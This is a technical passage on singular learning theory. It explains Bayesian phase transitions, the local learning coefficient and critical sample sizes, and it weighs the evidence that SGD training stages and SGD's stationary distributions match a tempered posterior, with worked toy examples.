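# Bayesian Phase Transitions and Training Stages under Stochastic Gradient Descent

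## Two kinds of phase transition and the hypothesis that links them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the function fits a set of data, and the loss measures how badly it fits. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close relative of it. At each step, the algorithm draws a small batch of examples, finds the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in that direction. Over many thousands of steps the parameters trace a path, and the training curve plots the loss along this path.

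Training loss can fall in steps separated by plateaus. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, computes an example from an exactly solvable network whose layers are all linear and whose target has four components of strength 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85. With small starting weights, the loss stays near its initial value for a while, then drops to about 71%, 45% and 21% of that value and finally to zero, with a plateau before each drop. The network learns one component at each drop. On each plateau, the parameters linger near a saddle point, where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss can still decrease in some direction. Any point with zero slope is called a critical point, including the bottom of a valley.

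*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) defines a dynamical transition as a training run moving from near one critical point to near a different one, without meeting another in between. The loss usually plateaus and then drops, but this sign can be missing. The loss curves of large language models, for instance, look mostly smooth. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, guessed at the reason in an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. A big network learns many things at once, so even while one part of it sits at a critical point, the rest keeps improving and the total loss never goes flat.

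Bayesian statistics also has a kind of phase transition, which involves no training run. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every parameter setting, and as the data grow, most of that probability can shift abruptly from one region of parameter space to another. The hypothesis linking the two kinds is, roughly, that when a training run passes from one solution to another, a Bayesian learner with the same network would also have switched between those solutions at some amount of data. The hypothesis is attractive because the Bayesian transition has a precise definition and well-developed mathematics, which the drop in a training curve has lacked.

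### The posterior and its phases

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over parameter settings w before any data arrive. After n data points it holds a posterior, which is proportional to

exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w),

where L_n(w) is the average loss of w on those n points, measured as minus the log of the probability that the network gives to the data. Settings that fit badly lose weight exponentially fast as n grows. "Learning" here means the change in this whole distribution as n increases. Nothing takes steps, and no time passes in the sense in which a training run takes time.

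In classical statistical models, which statisticians call regular, this process is a gradual increase in confidence. Each parameter setting gives a different distribution over data, the loss has a single lowest point, and the loss is bowl-shaped around that point. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, describes the posterior for these models as a bell curve that narrows around the lowest point.

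Neural networks are not regular, most simply because many parameter settings compute the same function. For example, if a hidden unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's behavior unchanged. This freedom exists almost everywhere in parameter space and would be only a technical nuisance on its own. But different kinds of solution have different amounts of freedom, as Murfet explained to Filan. If a solution leaves a unit unused, for example, that unit's weights can vary in ways they could not if the solution relied on it. Degeneracy is the general word for directions in which the parameters can move with little or no change in the loss.

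A phase is a region of parameter space around one kind of solution, usually a critical point of the loss. Chen and colleagues use the word loosely, and there is some choice in where to draw the boundaries. The posterior divides its probability among the phases. Which phase gets the most at a given n depends on how well the best point in each phase fits the data and on how degenerate the loss is around that point.

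### Measuring degeneracy by volume

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, puts a number on degeneracy. It comes from asking how much room there is near a solution for parameters that are almost as good. Take all the nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the solution's, measure the volume they fill, and let ε shrink. For loss functions that are smooth enough (real-analytic, in the theory's terms) the volume behaves like

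V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where C is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that usually matters much less than λ. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so more nearby parameters do almost as well.

Levine works through two small cases. If the loss is w² for a single parameter, the values of w with loss within ε of the minimum form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. In the same way, a bowl in d parameters gives λ = d/2. The second case is the two-parameter loss a²b², which is zero along both axes. The region with loss within ε is cross-shaped and its area scales as √ε · log(1/ε), so λ is still 1/2, compared with 1 for a two-parameter bowl. At ε = 0.0001, on the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, this region has an area of about 0.22, compared with about 0.0003 for the bowl a² + b².

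According to a rule of thumb from Murfet, if the loss near a solution looks like a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. With ten parameters, ten squares give a λ of 5, and eight squares give a λ of 4 because two directions are free. Real networks have more complicated singularities, which can make λ hard to find, but half the number of constrained directions is still a good way to picture it. People read λ as a measure of complexity because a solution that pins down more parameters has a higher λ.

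The definition assumes a local minimum. At a saddle, some directions lead downhill, so the volume of parameters with loss at most ε above the saddle's does not shrink to zero as ε does, and the exponent loses its meaning. Yet training in the linear network above lingers near saddles. Levine lists choosing the right quantity at a saddle as an open problem.

### The free energy formula and the critical sample size

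The free energy of a phase α is minus the log of the prior-weighted likelihood summed over that phase, so the phase with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability. For large n it has a simple approximate form:

F(α) ≈ n L(α) + λ(α) log n + c(α).

L(α) is the lowest loss in the phase, and λ(α) is its learning coefficient. The constant c(α) contains the remaining terms, including the effect of the phase's prior probability.

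The middle term follows from the volume law. After n data points, a parameter whose loss exceeds the best in its phase by much more than 1/n has negligible weight, because exp(−n × excess loss) is tiny. The parameters that still matter are those with loss within about 1/n of the best, and by the volume law they occupy a volume of roughly n^(−λ). The negative log of this volume is λ log n. The free energy is therefore a penalty for poor fit, which grows in proportion to n, plus a penalty for complexity, which grows only with log n.

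Compare two phases α and β, and write ΔL for the loss of β minus the loss of α, with Δλ and Δc defined the same way. The posterior switches from α to β where the two free energies are equal:

n ΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0.

The solution is the critical sample size. Suppose β has the lower loss by 0.01 and the higher learning coefficient by 2, and the constants are equal. Then the equation becomes 0.01 n = 2 log n, which gives n ≈ 1,457. (There is a second solution near n = 1, where the approximation doesn't hold.) At n = 1,000 the simpler phase α has about 45 times as much posterior probability as β, and at n = 2,000 β has about 120 times as much as α. The change looks like a jump on a large scale, but it happens gradually over a range of sample sizes.

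The equation also shows which way transitions normally go. For very large n, the term n ΔL outgrows the others, so the posterior eventually favors the phase with the lower loss. A transition requires that the posterior favored the other phase at smaller n, and if the constants are similar, this can only happen if the other phase has a lower λ. So as n grows, the posterior moves from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. If β were both more accurate and simpler, the posterior would favor it from the start and there would be no transition.

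A reversal normally raises λ, but there are two exceptions. First, a large gap between the constants can produce a reversal without any rise in λ, or prevent one that λ would have produced. Even when it does neither, it changes the critical sample size. In the example above, adding 5 to Δc raises the critical sample size from 1,457 to about 2,020, and subtracting 5 lowers it to about 850. Second, when the two phases have the same loss, the term in n vanishes and the posterior gradually shifts towards the phase with the lower λ, so a reversal can reduce complexity. This matters for networks that already fit their training data perfectly and go on changing. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), a mathematical study of noisy descent among such equally good solutions, cites growing empirical evidence that training moves to more degenerate solutions at similar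 loss, and that such moves go with better generalization.

Chen and colleagues distinguish global from local phase transitions. In a global transition, phase α has the highest posterior probability before the critical sample size and phase β has the highest after it. In a local transition, α and β only swap places in the ranking of phases by posterior probability. Chen and colleagues generally mean the local kind, which is the weaker notion because two phases can swap ranks while another phase holds nearly all the probability, so that a sample from the posterior would almost never land in either of the two.

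The formula behind these predictions is exact only in the limit of large n, but a transition happens at a particular finite n. Chen and colleagues call this a fundamental tension and doubt that theory alone can settle whether the formula is good enough for a given network and range of n. Murfet said in the interview that the neglected lower-order terms could in principle prevent the predicted transitions even in toy systems. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay by a sympathetic critic, argues more sharply that finite-size effects and high dimension limit how far the theory applies to real networks, even if one accepts modeling their learning as Bayesian. The concern seems right for large models, because a network with millions of parameters may never see enough data for log n terms to dominate the constants, and nobody knows how to calculate those constants. In small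 models, one can check the predictions by sampling the posterior.

### Where the hypothesis came from

The Bayesian half comes from the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, who built singular learning theory, which extends Bayesian asymptotics to models that are not regular. Later authors cite Section 7.6 of Watanabe's 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* for phase transitions in the posterior. In the 2024 review, Watanabe restates the result that the free energy of the whole model is, to leading order, the minimum of the free energies of its regions, so the region where the posterior concentrates "jumps from a neighborhood to another one as sample size increases". Watanabe lists this as a problem for AI alignment because jumps make it hard to tell whether a learning process has gone wrong, but does not claim that SGD makes the same jumps.

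In 2023, a group that included Murfet proposed developmental interpretability, a research programme that aims to understand a trained network through the stages in which its structure formed. The group conjectured that most of what deep learning researchers call phase transitions during training are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense. It conceded that the status of these training transitions was unclear, because in physics a phase transition belongs to a large ensemble, and a single training run is more like one particle. Later that year, Chen and colleagues stated the idea more precisely as the Bayesian Antecedent Hypothesis and tested it on a small network.

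Since then, researchers have used the conjecture as a working method. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the method as modeling the optimizer's path by an idealized Bayesian learning process, using singular learning theory to predict stages, and then testing the predictions on networks trained in the ordinary way. Evidence for the conjecture has grown more slowly than its use. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its relation to stages in SGD training is still conjectural.

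Some related work relies on much weaker assumptions than the conjecture. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as a small Bayesian model, with a Gaussian prior that keeps the samples close to that point. This can reveal a lot about the local shape of the loss, whether or not a Bayesian learner would ever have favoured that neighbourhood. A jump in the estimated LLC during training is therefore evidence that the run has reached a region where the loss has a different shape, but more evidence is needed to show that the posterior made the same move.

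### Three claims of increasing strength

The claim that training stages "are" Bayesian phase transitions can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not always evidence for another.

The weakest is the shared-landscape claim, that the posterior concentrates around the same critical points of the loss near which training runs slow down. One can test it by comparing the solutions that appear in posterior samples with those at which training plateaus. The claim implies nothing about the order in which either process visits the critical points.

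The antecedent claim is stronger. It holds that whenever a training run passes from α to β, the posterior's preference also switches from α to β at some sample size. The claim does not include the converse, so a Bayesian transition that no training run ever makes does not count against it. Because training has moved to a lower loss, ΔL is negative, and the test is whether the posterior preferred α at some smaller n. If the constants are similar, that means checking that the learning coefficient rose. A move to a region with both a lower loss and a lower learning coefficient would be a counterexample, unless the difference in constants made the posterior prefer α at small n. The claim is permissive about sample size, since the reversal may happen at any n, even one far from that used in training.

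The clock claim, the strongest, is that training time can stand in for sample size n. If so, one could calculate critical sample sizes in advance and infer the order of the training stages, and perhaps their timing. This claim would be the most useful for prediction, but it is by far the hardest to interpret, because the meaning of n depends on how the data arrive.

Suppose first that every batch consists of fresh examples. With B examples per batch, the run has used n = Bt examples after t steps, so n grows with time much as it does for a Bayesian learner. With batches of 20, the run would reach the critical sample size of 1,457 from the example above at about step 73. Language model training is often close to this case, since much of the text is used only once. The match is still loose, because the posterior at n weighs all n examples together, whereas each step of SGD uses only the current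 batch. Earlier examples affect that step only through the current parameters. Timing also depends on the learning rate (the size of each step), which does not appear in the equation for the critical sample size. Within limits, doubling the learning rate roughly halves the number of steps that a run spends on a plateau. Predicting when transitions happen would therefore need a conversion factor that the theory does not supply, though predicting their order might not.

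The correspondence fails in a more basic way when training makes repeated passes over a fixed dataset. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples for 4,500 passes in batches of 20, a total of 225,000 steps. Because n stayed at 1,000, the posterior never changed and had no transitions for the run to follow. The run might still visit phases in the order of their critical sample sizes, but training time would then have to be a proxy for something other than the amount of data. One candidate is an effective temperature, since multiplying the log-likelihood by a factor that rises during training has much the same effect on the posterior as raising n. Another is relaxation, in which the run starts far from the favoured region and takes time to find it. Neither explanation follows from the Bayesian theory alone.

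### A common cause and a missing step

The main argument for expecting a link is that the loss landscape governs both processes. Chen and colleagues note that singular learning theory ties the phases of the posterior to the singularities of the loss, and that in dynamical systems the critical points of a potential shape the paths of whatever moves downhill on it.

This is a good argument for the shared-landscape claim and a much weaker one for the other two. The posterior depends on how low each region is and how much volume it has near its lowest point, but not on what lies between regions. A training run depends on slopes, its starting point and any barriers in its way. A high barrier between α and β that takes up little volume would hardly change their free energies, but it could stop a run from ever crossing. Chen and colleagues therefore say that there is no necessary relation between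 the two kinds of transition. A Bayesian transition can lack a dynamical counterpart because the regions are far apart or a barrier separates them, in which case a run can stay trapped in a phase long after the posterior has shifted to another. They still think it reasonable to expect the antecedent claim to hold for many dynamical transitions, since any run that crosses must have had an open path.

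An early commenter on the 2023 programme objected that singular learning theory describes ideal Bayesian inference, which is computationally intractable, and had no account of how SGD relates to it. The commenter suggested developing a version of the theory for SGD itself, or for some tractable sampling method that converges to the posterior in the limit. In the second case, a geometric quantity might govern how long convergence takes, as λ governs how much data a Bayesian learner needs. Murfet has never really disputed the objection. Murfet told Filan that going from the posterior's behaviour to that of a training run is "not a theoretically justified step at this point", and that one makes the prediction by assuming some similarity between the processes and then checks whether the prediction holds.

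The gap between the Bayesian and SGD descriptions is still open. Levine poses it as a problem for mathematicians, to be attacked first in linear networks, where both descriptions are explicit. Levine also points out that Khan and Rue have derived SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The wall between α and β makes it fairly clear that a theory connecting the two descriptions would have to predict how long a noisy descent takes to get from one region to another, which can't be determined from the free energies of the regions.

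## Stochastic gradient descent as an approximate sampler of a tempered posterior

With a constant learning rate, SGD keeps moving around a minimum after reaching it, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Over many steps, the parameters it visits form a distribution, called the stationary distribution once it stops changing. A posterior is also a distribution over parameters, concentrated around good solutions. If the two distributions matched, SGD would in effect draw samples from a posterior, and a theory of that posterior would describe where training runs end up.

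This comparison usually uses a tempered posterior, which multiplies the log-likelihood by an inverse temperature β. With n data points, it behaves much like an ordinary posterior on nβ data points, so nβ can be called the equivalent sample size.

### SGD in a bowl-shaped valley

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derived the shape of the cloud of SGD iterates around a minimum because they wanted to sample from posteriors with little computation. They replace SGD with a simpler process by making four approximations. First, a batch gradient is an average over B examples, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately the true gradient plus Gaussian noise whose variance shrinks as 1/B. Second, they assume this noise has the same covariance everywhere the run goes near the minimum. Third, they assume the learning rate is small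 enough to approximate SGD's discrete steps by a continuous process. Fourth, they assume the loss is a quadratic bowl that curves upwards in every direction.

What remains is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the standard model of a particle on a spring that random kicks keep disturbing. Its stationary distribution is a Gaussian centred on the minimum, with a covariance Σ that satisfies

AΣ + ΣA = (η/B) C.

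Here η is the learning rate, A is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss (the Hessian), and C is the covariance of the gradient noise from a single example.

One parameter is enough to see what this means. Take the loss h w²/2, where h is the curvature, and let c be the noise variance for one example. Each step multiplies w by (1 − ηh) and adds noise of variance η²c/B, so the variance v of the cloud changes to (1 − ηh)²v + η²c/B. Setting the new variance equal to the old one gives

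v = ηc / (Bh(2 − ηh)) ≈ ηc / (2hB) when ηh is small.

With a flat prior, the posterior on n data points is proportional to exp(−n h w²/2), which has variance 1/(nh). The two variances agree when

n = 2B / (ηc).

The curvature cancels. With η = 0.01, B = 20 and c = 1, the small-step approximation gives an equivalent sample size of 4,000. The exact formula gives 3,980 if h = 1, a difference of about 0.5%.

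This result doesn't depend on the number of steps or the size of the dataset. The cloud is as wide as a posterior on 4,000 examples whether the training set has 1,000 or 100,000, and training ten times longer draws more points from the same cloud without narrowing it. In this picture, only a change in the learning rate or batch size acts like more data. Halving η or doubling B doubles the equivalent sample size. In the earlier example, the posterior's preference reversed at n = 1,457. A run with B = 20 and c = 1 has an equivalent sample size of 1,000 when η = 0.04 and 4,000 when η = 0.01, and it passes the critical value when η is about 0.027. Training recipes often lower the learning rate late in training, which raises the equivalent sample size.

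This counts against the claim that training time can stand in for sample size, at least for a run that has already settled. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, doesn't change the conclusion. Mandt and colleagues find that it rescales the cloud without changing its shape. At the common setting of 0.9, the variance is ten times larger, and the 4,000 above becomes 400.

With many parameters, a single learning rate can reproduce the posterior in every direction only if the noise is equally strong in all of them. For other cases, Mandt and colleagues derive the learning rate that gives the best overall compromise, and show that rescaling each step by the inverse of the noise covariance would recover the posterior exactly. They tested the theory on small models such as linear and logistic regression. On a linear regression predicting wine quality, the covariance of the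 SGD iterates closely matched the theory's prediction.

### Noise that follows the curvature

The cancellation of h depended on c being the same in steep and shallow directions, but c probably varies with curvature. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood and the model can reproduce the true distribution, the variance c of the single-example gradients at the minimum equals the curvature h, on average over the data. Putting c = h into the formula gives a stationary variance of η/(2B) in every direction, while the posterior variance is still 1/(nh). The equivalent sample size becomes 2B/(ηh). With the settings above, it is about 400 for a direction with curvature 10, 4,000 for curvature 1 and 400,000 for curvature 0.01. Because the equivalent sample size differs between directions, no single tempered posterior matches the stationary distribution.

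*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) derives the same equal spread in the general case and shows that finite steps widen the distribution of iterates in the steepest directions. This mismatch with the posterior matters for the hypothesis because the λ log n term in the free energy comes from the posterior spreading through all the volume available along flat directions, and a distribution whose width ignores curvature weights that volume differently.

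According to *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021), SGD noise near a local minimum is proportional to both the curvature and the remaining loss. The noise therefore almost vanishes when a network fits its training data perfectly, and the equivalent sample size goes to infinity. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, where they fitted a temperature to networks trained at different learning rates. In networks too small to fit the data perfectly, the temperature rose steadily with the learning rate. In larger networks, it effectively dropped to zero at low learning rates, and SGD just minimized the loss.

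Neither noise model has much support at saddle points. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II* (2021) argues that noise proportional to the Hessian is a justified approximation only close to a global minimum. At a saddle, such noise can't be well defined, because the curvature is negative in some direction and a variance can't be negative. Training plateaus often sit near saddles, so the theory is weakest during those stages of training.

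The online teaching page *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* uses simulations to compare SGD with exact posteriors in two-parameter models. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation, fitted to 200 points in batches of 10 with η = 0.1, the distribution of SGD iterates closely matches the posterior. The match is partly luck, because the curvatures for the mean and the log standard deviation are about 1 and 2, close enough that curvature-dependent noise causes only a small mismatch.

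The other model mixes two bell curves, with an unknown mixing weight a and an unknown centre b for one of them. Its loss is degenerate where either is zero. The Gaussian theory linking SGD to the posterior centres the SGD positions at the best fit, a = 0.49, b = 0.14. Over 290,000 steps, however, the average SGD position is a = 0.31, b = 0.20, much closer to the posterior mean of a = 0.34, b = 0.24. SGD can therefore resemble the posterior even where the Gaussian theory fails.

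In a completely flat direction, SGD has no stationary distribution to compare with the tempered posterior. When h = 0, nothing pulls the parameter back, so its variance grows by η²c/B at every step without limit. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) derives a similar result from the discrete updates, finding that nearly flat directions have no stationary distribution and that runs diffuse along valleys at a rate proportional to the learning rate. Noisy motion along whole curves of minima, the subject of *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, needs separate treatment.

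### Steady states with a current

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, studied what SGD samples when the noise is uneven. They assume that SGD has a unique stationary distribution and write it as exp(−Φ(w)/T), where T = η/(2B) is the temperature and Φ, the implicit potential, takes the place of the loss. They prove that Φ equals the loss if and only if the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in all directions and at all points. Otherwise, the points where SGD spends most of its time are generally not critical points of the loss.

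Uneven noise can also keep SGD out of thermal equilibrium, in which any path is as likely as the same path run backwards. Out of equilibrium, the distribution of runs can stay constant while individual runs circulate within it. Chaudhari and Soatto prove, under a further assumption about the force that drives this circulation, that the most likely paths of SGD contain closed loops.

In small image classifiers trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small color photographs, the covariance matrix of the gradient noise had a rank of only 0.3% to 2% of the number of parameters. Nearly all directions therefore received almost no noise, which rules out isotropic noise. The pattern was almost identical at 20%, 40% and 100% of training, which supports Mandt and colleagues' assumption that the noise is constant.

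They then trained a small network on shrunken digits for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data) and discarded the first 1,000. The weights' movements had slow periodic components and stayed correlated over very long times, unlike Brownian motion, in which a particle is moved only by random kicks. The gradient over the full dataset fell only by a factor of about three. The noise measurement seems solid, but the evidence for loops is less direct, because a slow drift along nearly flat directions might produce similar patterns.

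If SGD follows Φ, ranking phases by loss and learning coefficient uses the wrong function. According to the theory, the discrepancy grows with η/B, so it should matter most with small batches and high learning rates.

Recent work still treats a tempered posterior as SGD's equilibrium. For example, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) does so under conditions that include slowly varying and non-degenerate noise. A noise covariance with 1% of full rank fails the non-degeneracy condition. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) attributes SGD's departure from Bayesian inference to uneven noise and degenerate losses, and cites work showing that SGD, unlike a Bayesian learner, can get stuck along a degenerate direction.

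### Comparing functions instead of parameters

Two samples of network parameters can look quite different and still contain networks that behave alike. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, therefore compared functions rather than parameters. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images and a separate test set of 100. They counted two trained networks as the same function if both gave the same answers on all 100 test images, out of about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers.

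*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* reports an experiment in which a network was trained a million times from random starting weights. Each run stopped after the first epoch with no training errors, and the frequency of each resulting function was recorded. A million samples were also drawn from the posterior of a Gaussian process, which is what a Bayesian neural network becomes when its layers are infinitely wide. The 913 functions found by both methods made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples, and the two probabilities for a shared function typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

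The agreement also appeared with other optimizers, convolutional networks on clothing images, and a recurrent network on film reviews, and it grew closer as the training set increased from 1,000 to 20,000 images. The agreement broke down when they randomized 20% of the labels. The functions that both methods found held 99.3% of the posterior probability but accounted for only 24.3% of the training runs. The average test error was 13.4% for the optimizer and 5.8% for the posterior.

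Mingard and colleagues explain both results by how much of parameter space each function occupies. On clean data, some functions occupy vastly more volume than others, so a training run is likely to reach one of them regardless of the details of its path. With random labels, the differences in volume are smaller, so those details matter.

This result is weaker evidence for the hypothesis about stages than it looks. The runs stopped as soon as the training errors reached zero, so no stationary distribution was involved, and the experiment compares only endpoints. The Gaussian-process posterior for the main experiment is a single bell-shaped distribution over the network's outputs, so it has no separate phases between which a preference could reverse. The result does show that SGD can match the posterior without equilibrating, which does not follow from the arguments based on stationary distributions.

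### Slow diffusion and reachable regions

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, ICLR 2026) is the most direct attempt to bring singular learning theory into the account of SGD as a sampler. It starts from the observation that weights late in training move more slowly than they would under Brownian motion. A Brownian particle's distance from its starting point grows as t^(1/2), whereas the distance in the paper's networks, after a fast early phase, grows as t^(1/d), where d, the walk dimension, is at least 2. The paper models this as diffusion through a porous material, with the low-loss parameters as the pores.

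Two exponents describe the material. One is the LLC, λ, from the volume law. The other, the spectral dimension d_s, measures how much volume a run actually explores, which grows with time as t^(d_s/2). A relation from the physics of porous media connects them:

d = 2λ/d_s.

If runs cannot explore more than the available volume, then d_s ≤ λ, which makes d at least 2 and the diffusion slow. Hennick and De Baerdemacker next average over small-scale detail up to a chosen length ξ, which gives an effective diffusion coefficient

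D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s).

Hennick and De Baerdemacker show that, in a region where D is constant, the steady-state distribution is proportional to exp(−γL/D), where γ sets the strength of the downhill pull. Apart from the prior, this is again a tempered posterior, with an equivalent sample size of γ/D. The temperature depends on the geometry of the region and on how freely a run moves in it, whereas for Mandt and colleagues it depended only on the learning rate, the batch size and the noise. Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret the result as a Bayesian posterior corrected for which regions SGD can reach.

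The correction makes regions with a higher LLC colder when ξ is above 1 and hotter when ξ is below 1. For example, a region with λ = 2d_s has D = 1/4 at ξ = 2 and D = 4 at ξ = 0.5, while a region with λ = d_s has D = 1 at both. Whether ξ is above or below 1 depends on the units of length, because the derivation drops a constant. Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe diffusion as faster where the LLC is low, which holds for ξ above 1, but they chose ξ = 0.5 in their experiment.

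They tested slow diffusion on MNIST classifiers, small language models and fine-tuned image models. The table below gives some of the results, where α is the fitted power of time and r² measures the quality of the fit.

| Model | λ | d_s | α | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M (language) | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| TinyLlama-15M (language) | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| TinyStories-33M (language) | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
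| ResNet18 (images) | 72.05 | 0.57 | 0.004 | about 1 |
| VGG16 (images) | 159.7 | 0.14 | 0.001 | about 1 |

The fits are good evidence of slow diffusion but almost no evidence about the LLC. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculate d_s from the slope of the fitted line and the measured λ, as d_s = 2λα, so any other value of λ would have fitted the displacements equally well. For the same reason, checking that d_s stays below λ only tests whether α is below 1/2. They also report that total displacement correlates strongly with the average LLC across MNIST networks trained with large batches and low learning rates. This is better evidence for the LLC's role because it doesn't rely on the fitted d_s.

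Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the steady state by training a classifier with two hidden layers of 64 units on a toy dataset of 512 points in two interlocking crescents. They trained it from 500 random starting points, dropped the runs that failed to converge, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared the frequency of each cluster under SGD and under an approximate posterior. One cluster was more frequent under SGD than under the posterior. After they corrected the SGD frequencies with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero for identical distributions) of 0.009.

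The match is close, but it is a weak test because they chose ξ to make the theoretical distribution fit the observed one. They also started the posterior sampler, SGLD, from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and LLC, so the sampled posterior would probably also miss any region that SGD never reached. Starting SGLD elsewhere might not have helped much, since *From Global to Local* (2025) argues that even SGLD is unlikely to converge globally on degenerate losses. Each run lasted only 200 epochs of four batches, or 800 steps. At their learning rate of 0.01, the effect of the starting point along a direction with curvature h takes about 100/h steps to fade, so any direction with curvature below about 0.125 had not settled.

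The theory needs large batches, plain SGD, a steady state (which the abstract qualifies with "if it exists"), and a single diffusion coefficient for all directions. Hennick and De Baerdemacker justify the single coefficient by noting that the noise matrix comes arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity as η/B shrinks. But the whole matrix is shrinking to zero, and its unevenness relative to its own size stays the same. In Chaudhari and Soatto's analysis, this unevenness made Φ differ from the loss, so their objection still stands.

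The most important assumption for the hypothesis about stages is that the LLC is locally constant. Hennick and De Baerdemacker note that this tends to hold away from phase transitions. In small-batch runs, they saw the weights and the LLC jump suddenly at the same time as accuracy, and they say that describing these jumps would require an extra term that they did not analyze. Their theory therefore covers the stretches between transitions. It also gives the distribution within one region, while a Bayesian transition concerns the balance of probability between two regions.

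### Before the stationary distribution

If SGD did have a tempered posterior as its stationary distribution, we could predict which region most runs would occupy after a very long time at a given learning rate and batch size, and which way the balance would shift if the learning rate fell. We could not predict the order in which a run passes through regions on the way there. Mandt and colleagues write that their assumptions often fail in the early search phase, and that it is hard to say anything general about it.

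Chaudhari and Soatto constructed an example in which the stationary distribution doesn't determine the path. It has two valleys separated by a saddle, and a family of force fields that all have the same stationary distribution. With no rotation in the field, the most likely places are the two critical points at the bottoms of the valleys, whereas with strong rotation, paths circle the saddle. Chaudhari and Soatto chose these fields directly instead of deriving them from a loss and its minibatch noise, so the example is not evidence that networks behave this way.

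Even in a simple bowl, no single sample size describes SGD's approach to the steady state. Suppose many runs start with variance 1 around the minimum, with η = 0.01, B = 20 and c = 1. In a direction with curvature 1, the runs are as spread out as a posterior on about 7 data points after 100 steps, 1,700 after 400 and nearly 4,000 after 800, so training longer during this period acts like adding data. In a direction with curvature 0.01, the equivalent sample size starts at 100 and reaches only 117 after 800 steps. Steep directions settle first, but this order of learning comes from the curvatures, not from a comparison of free energies.

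Barriers are a worse problem because, as Mandt and colleagues note, the time a noisy process takes to leave a valley typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. At an equivalent sample size of 4,000, a barrier of 0.001 in the loss slows the crossing by a factor of about e⁴, or 55. A barrier of 0.01 slows it by e⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁷, and no training run would last long enough to cross it. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a run can stay in the wrong valley permanently if the noise is taken to zero before the training time is taken to infinity. Taking the limits in the opposite order gives the posterior's answer.

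For runs that stop early, Mingard and colleagues suggest evolution as a better analogy than equilibrium. Evolutionary search often finds common structures before rare ones because there are more ways to arrive at them. If the same holds for SGD, runs would tend to reach large, degenerate regions first, and training could move from simple to complex solutions much as the posterior does with growing n, without ever reaching a stationary distribution. Their experiments can't confirm that training stages follow this pattern, because they counted only functions that already fitted the training set perfectly.

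## One- and two-parameter models with degenerate minima

For a model with one or two parameters, one can derive the posterior in a few lines of algebra and simulate thousands of training runs to see where they end up. The models here predict y from x as Q(w)·x, where Q is a polynomial in the parameters w. Because x and y are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the best prediction is always zero. With squared error, the expected loss is Q(w)² + 1, so every w with Q(w) = 0 is an equally good solution. The choice of Q determines how degenerate each solution is. Unless noted otherwise, SGD uses batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.01.

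### What the posterior prefers

The solutions have equal loss, so the posterior shifts towards the most degenerate of them as the sample size n grows, at a rate that depends on the difference between their learning coefficients.

With one parameter, a loss that behaves like u^(2k) at distance u from its minimum has λ = 1/(2k). The two-parameter loss (w1² + w2²)²w1² is zero along the line w1 = 0. Away from the origin, the factor (w1² + w2²)² is positive, so the loss is quadratic in w1 and λ is 1/2. At the origin, the loss in polar coordinates is r⁶cos²θ. Larsson's *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* gives the general rule that a coordinate entering the loss as r^(2k) and the volume element as r^h contributes (h + 1)/(2k), and λ is the smallest contribution. Here r contributes 2/6 and the angle contributes 1/2, so λ is 1/3.

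For (w1² + w2²)²w1⁴ the polar form is r⁸cos⁴θ, and both coordinates contribute 1/4. Points on the line away from the origin also have λ = 1/4. The origin and the line therefore tie, and they differ only in the multiplicity m, which is 2 at the origin, where two coordinates attain the minimum together, and 1 elsewhere. (Some accounts of such models use a convention that doubles λ for simple powers.)

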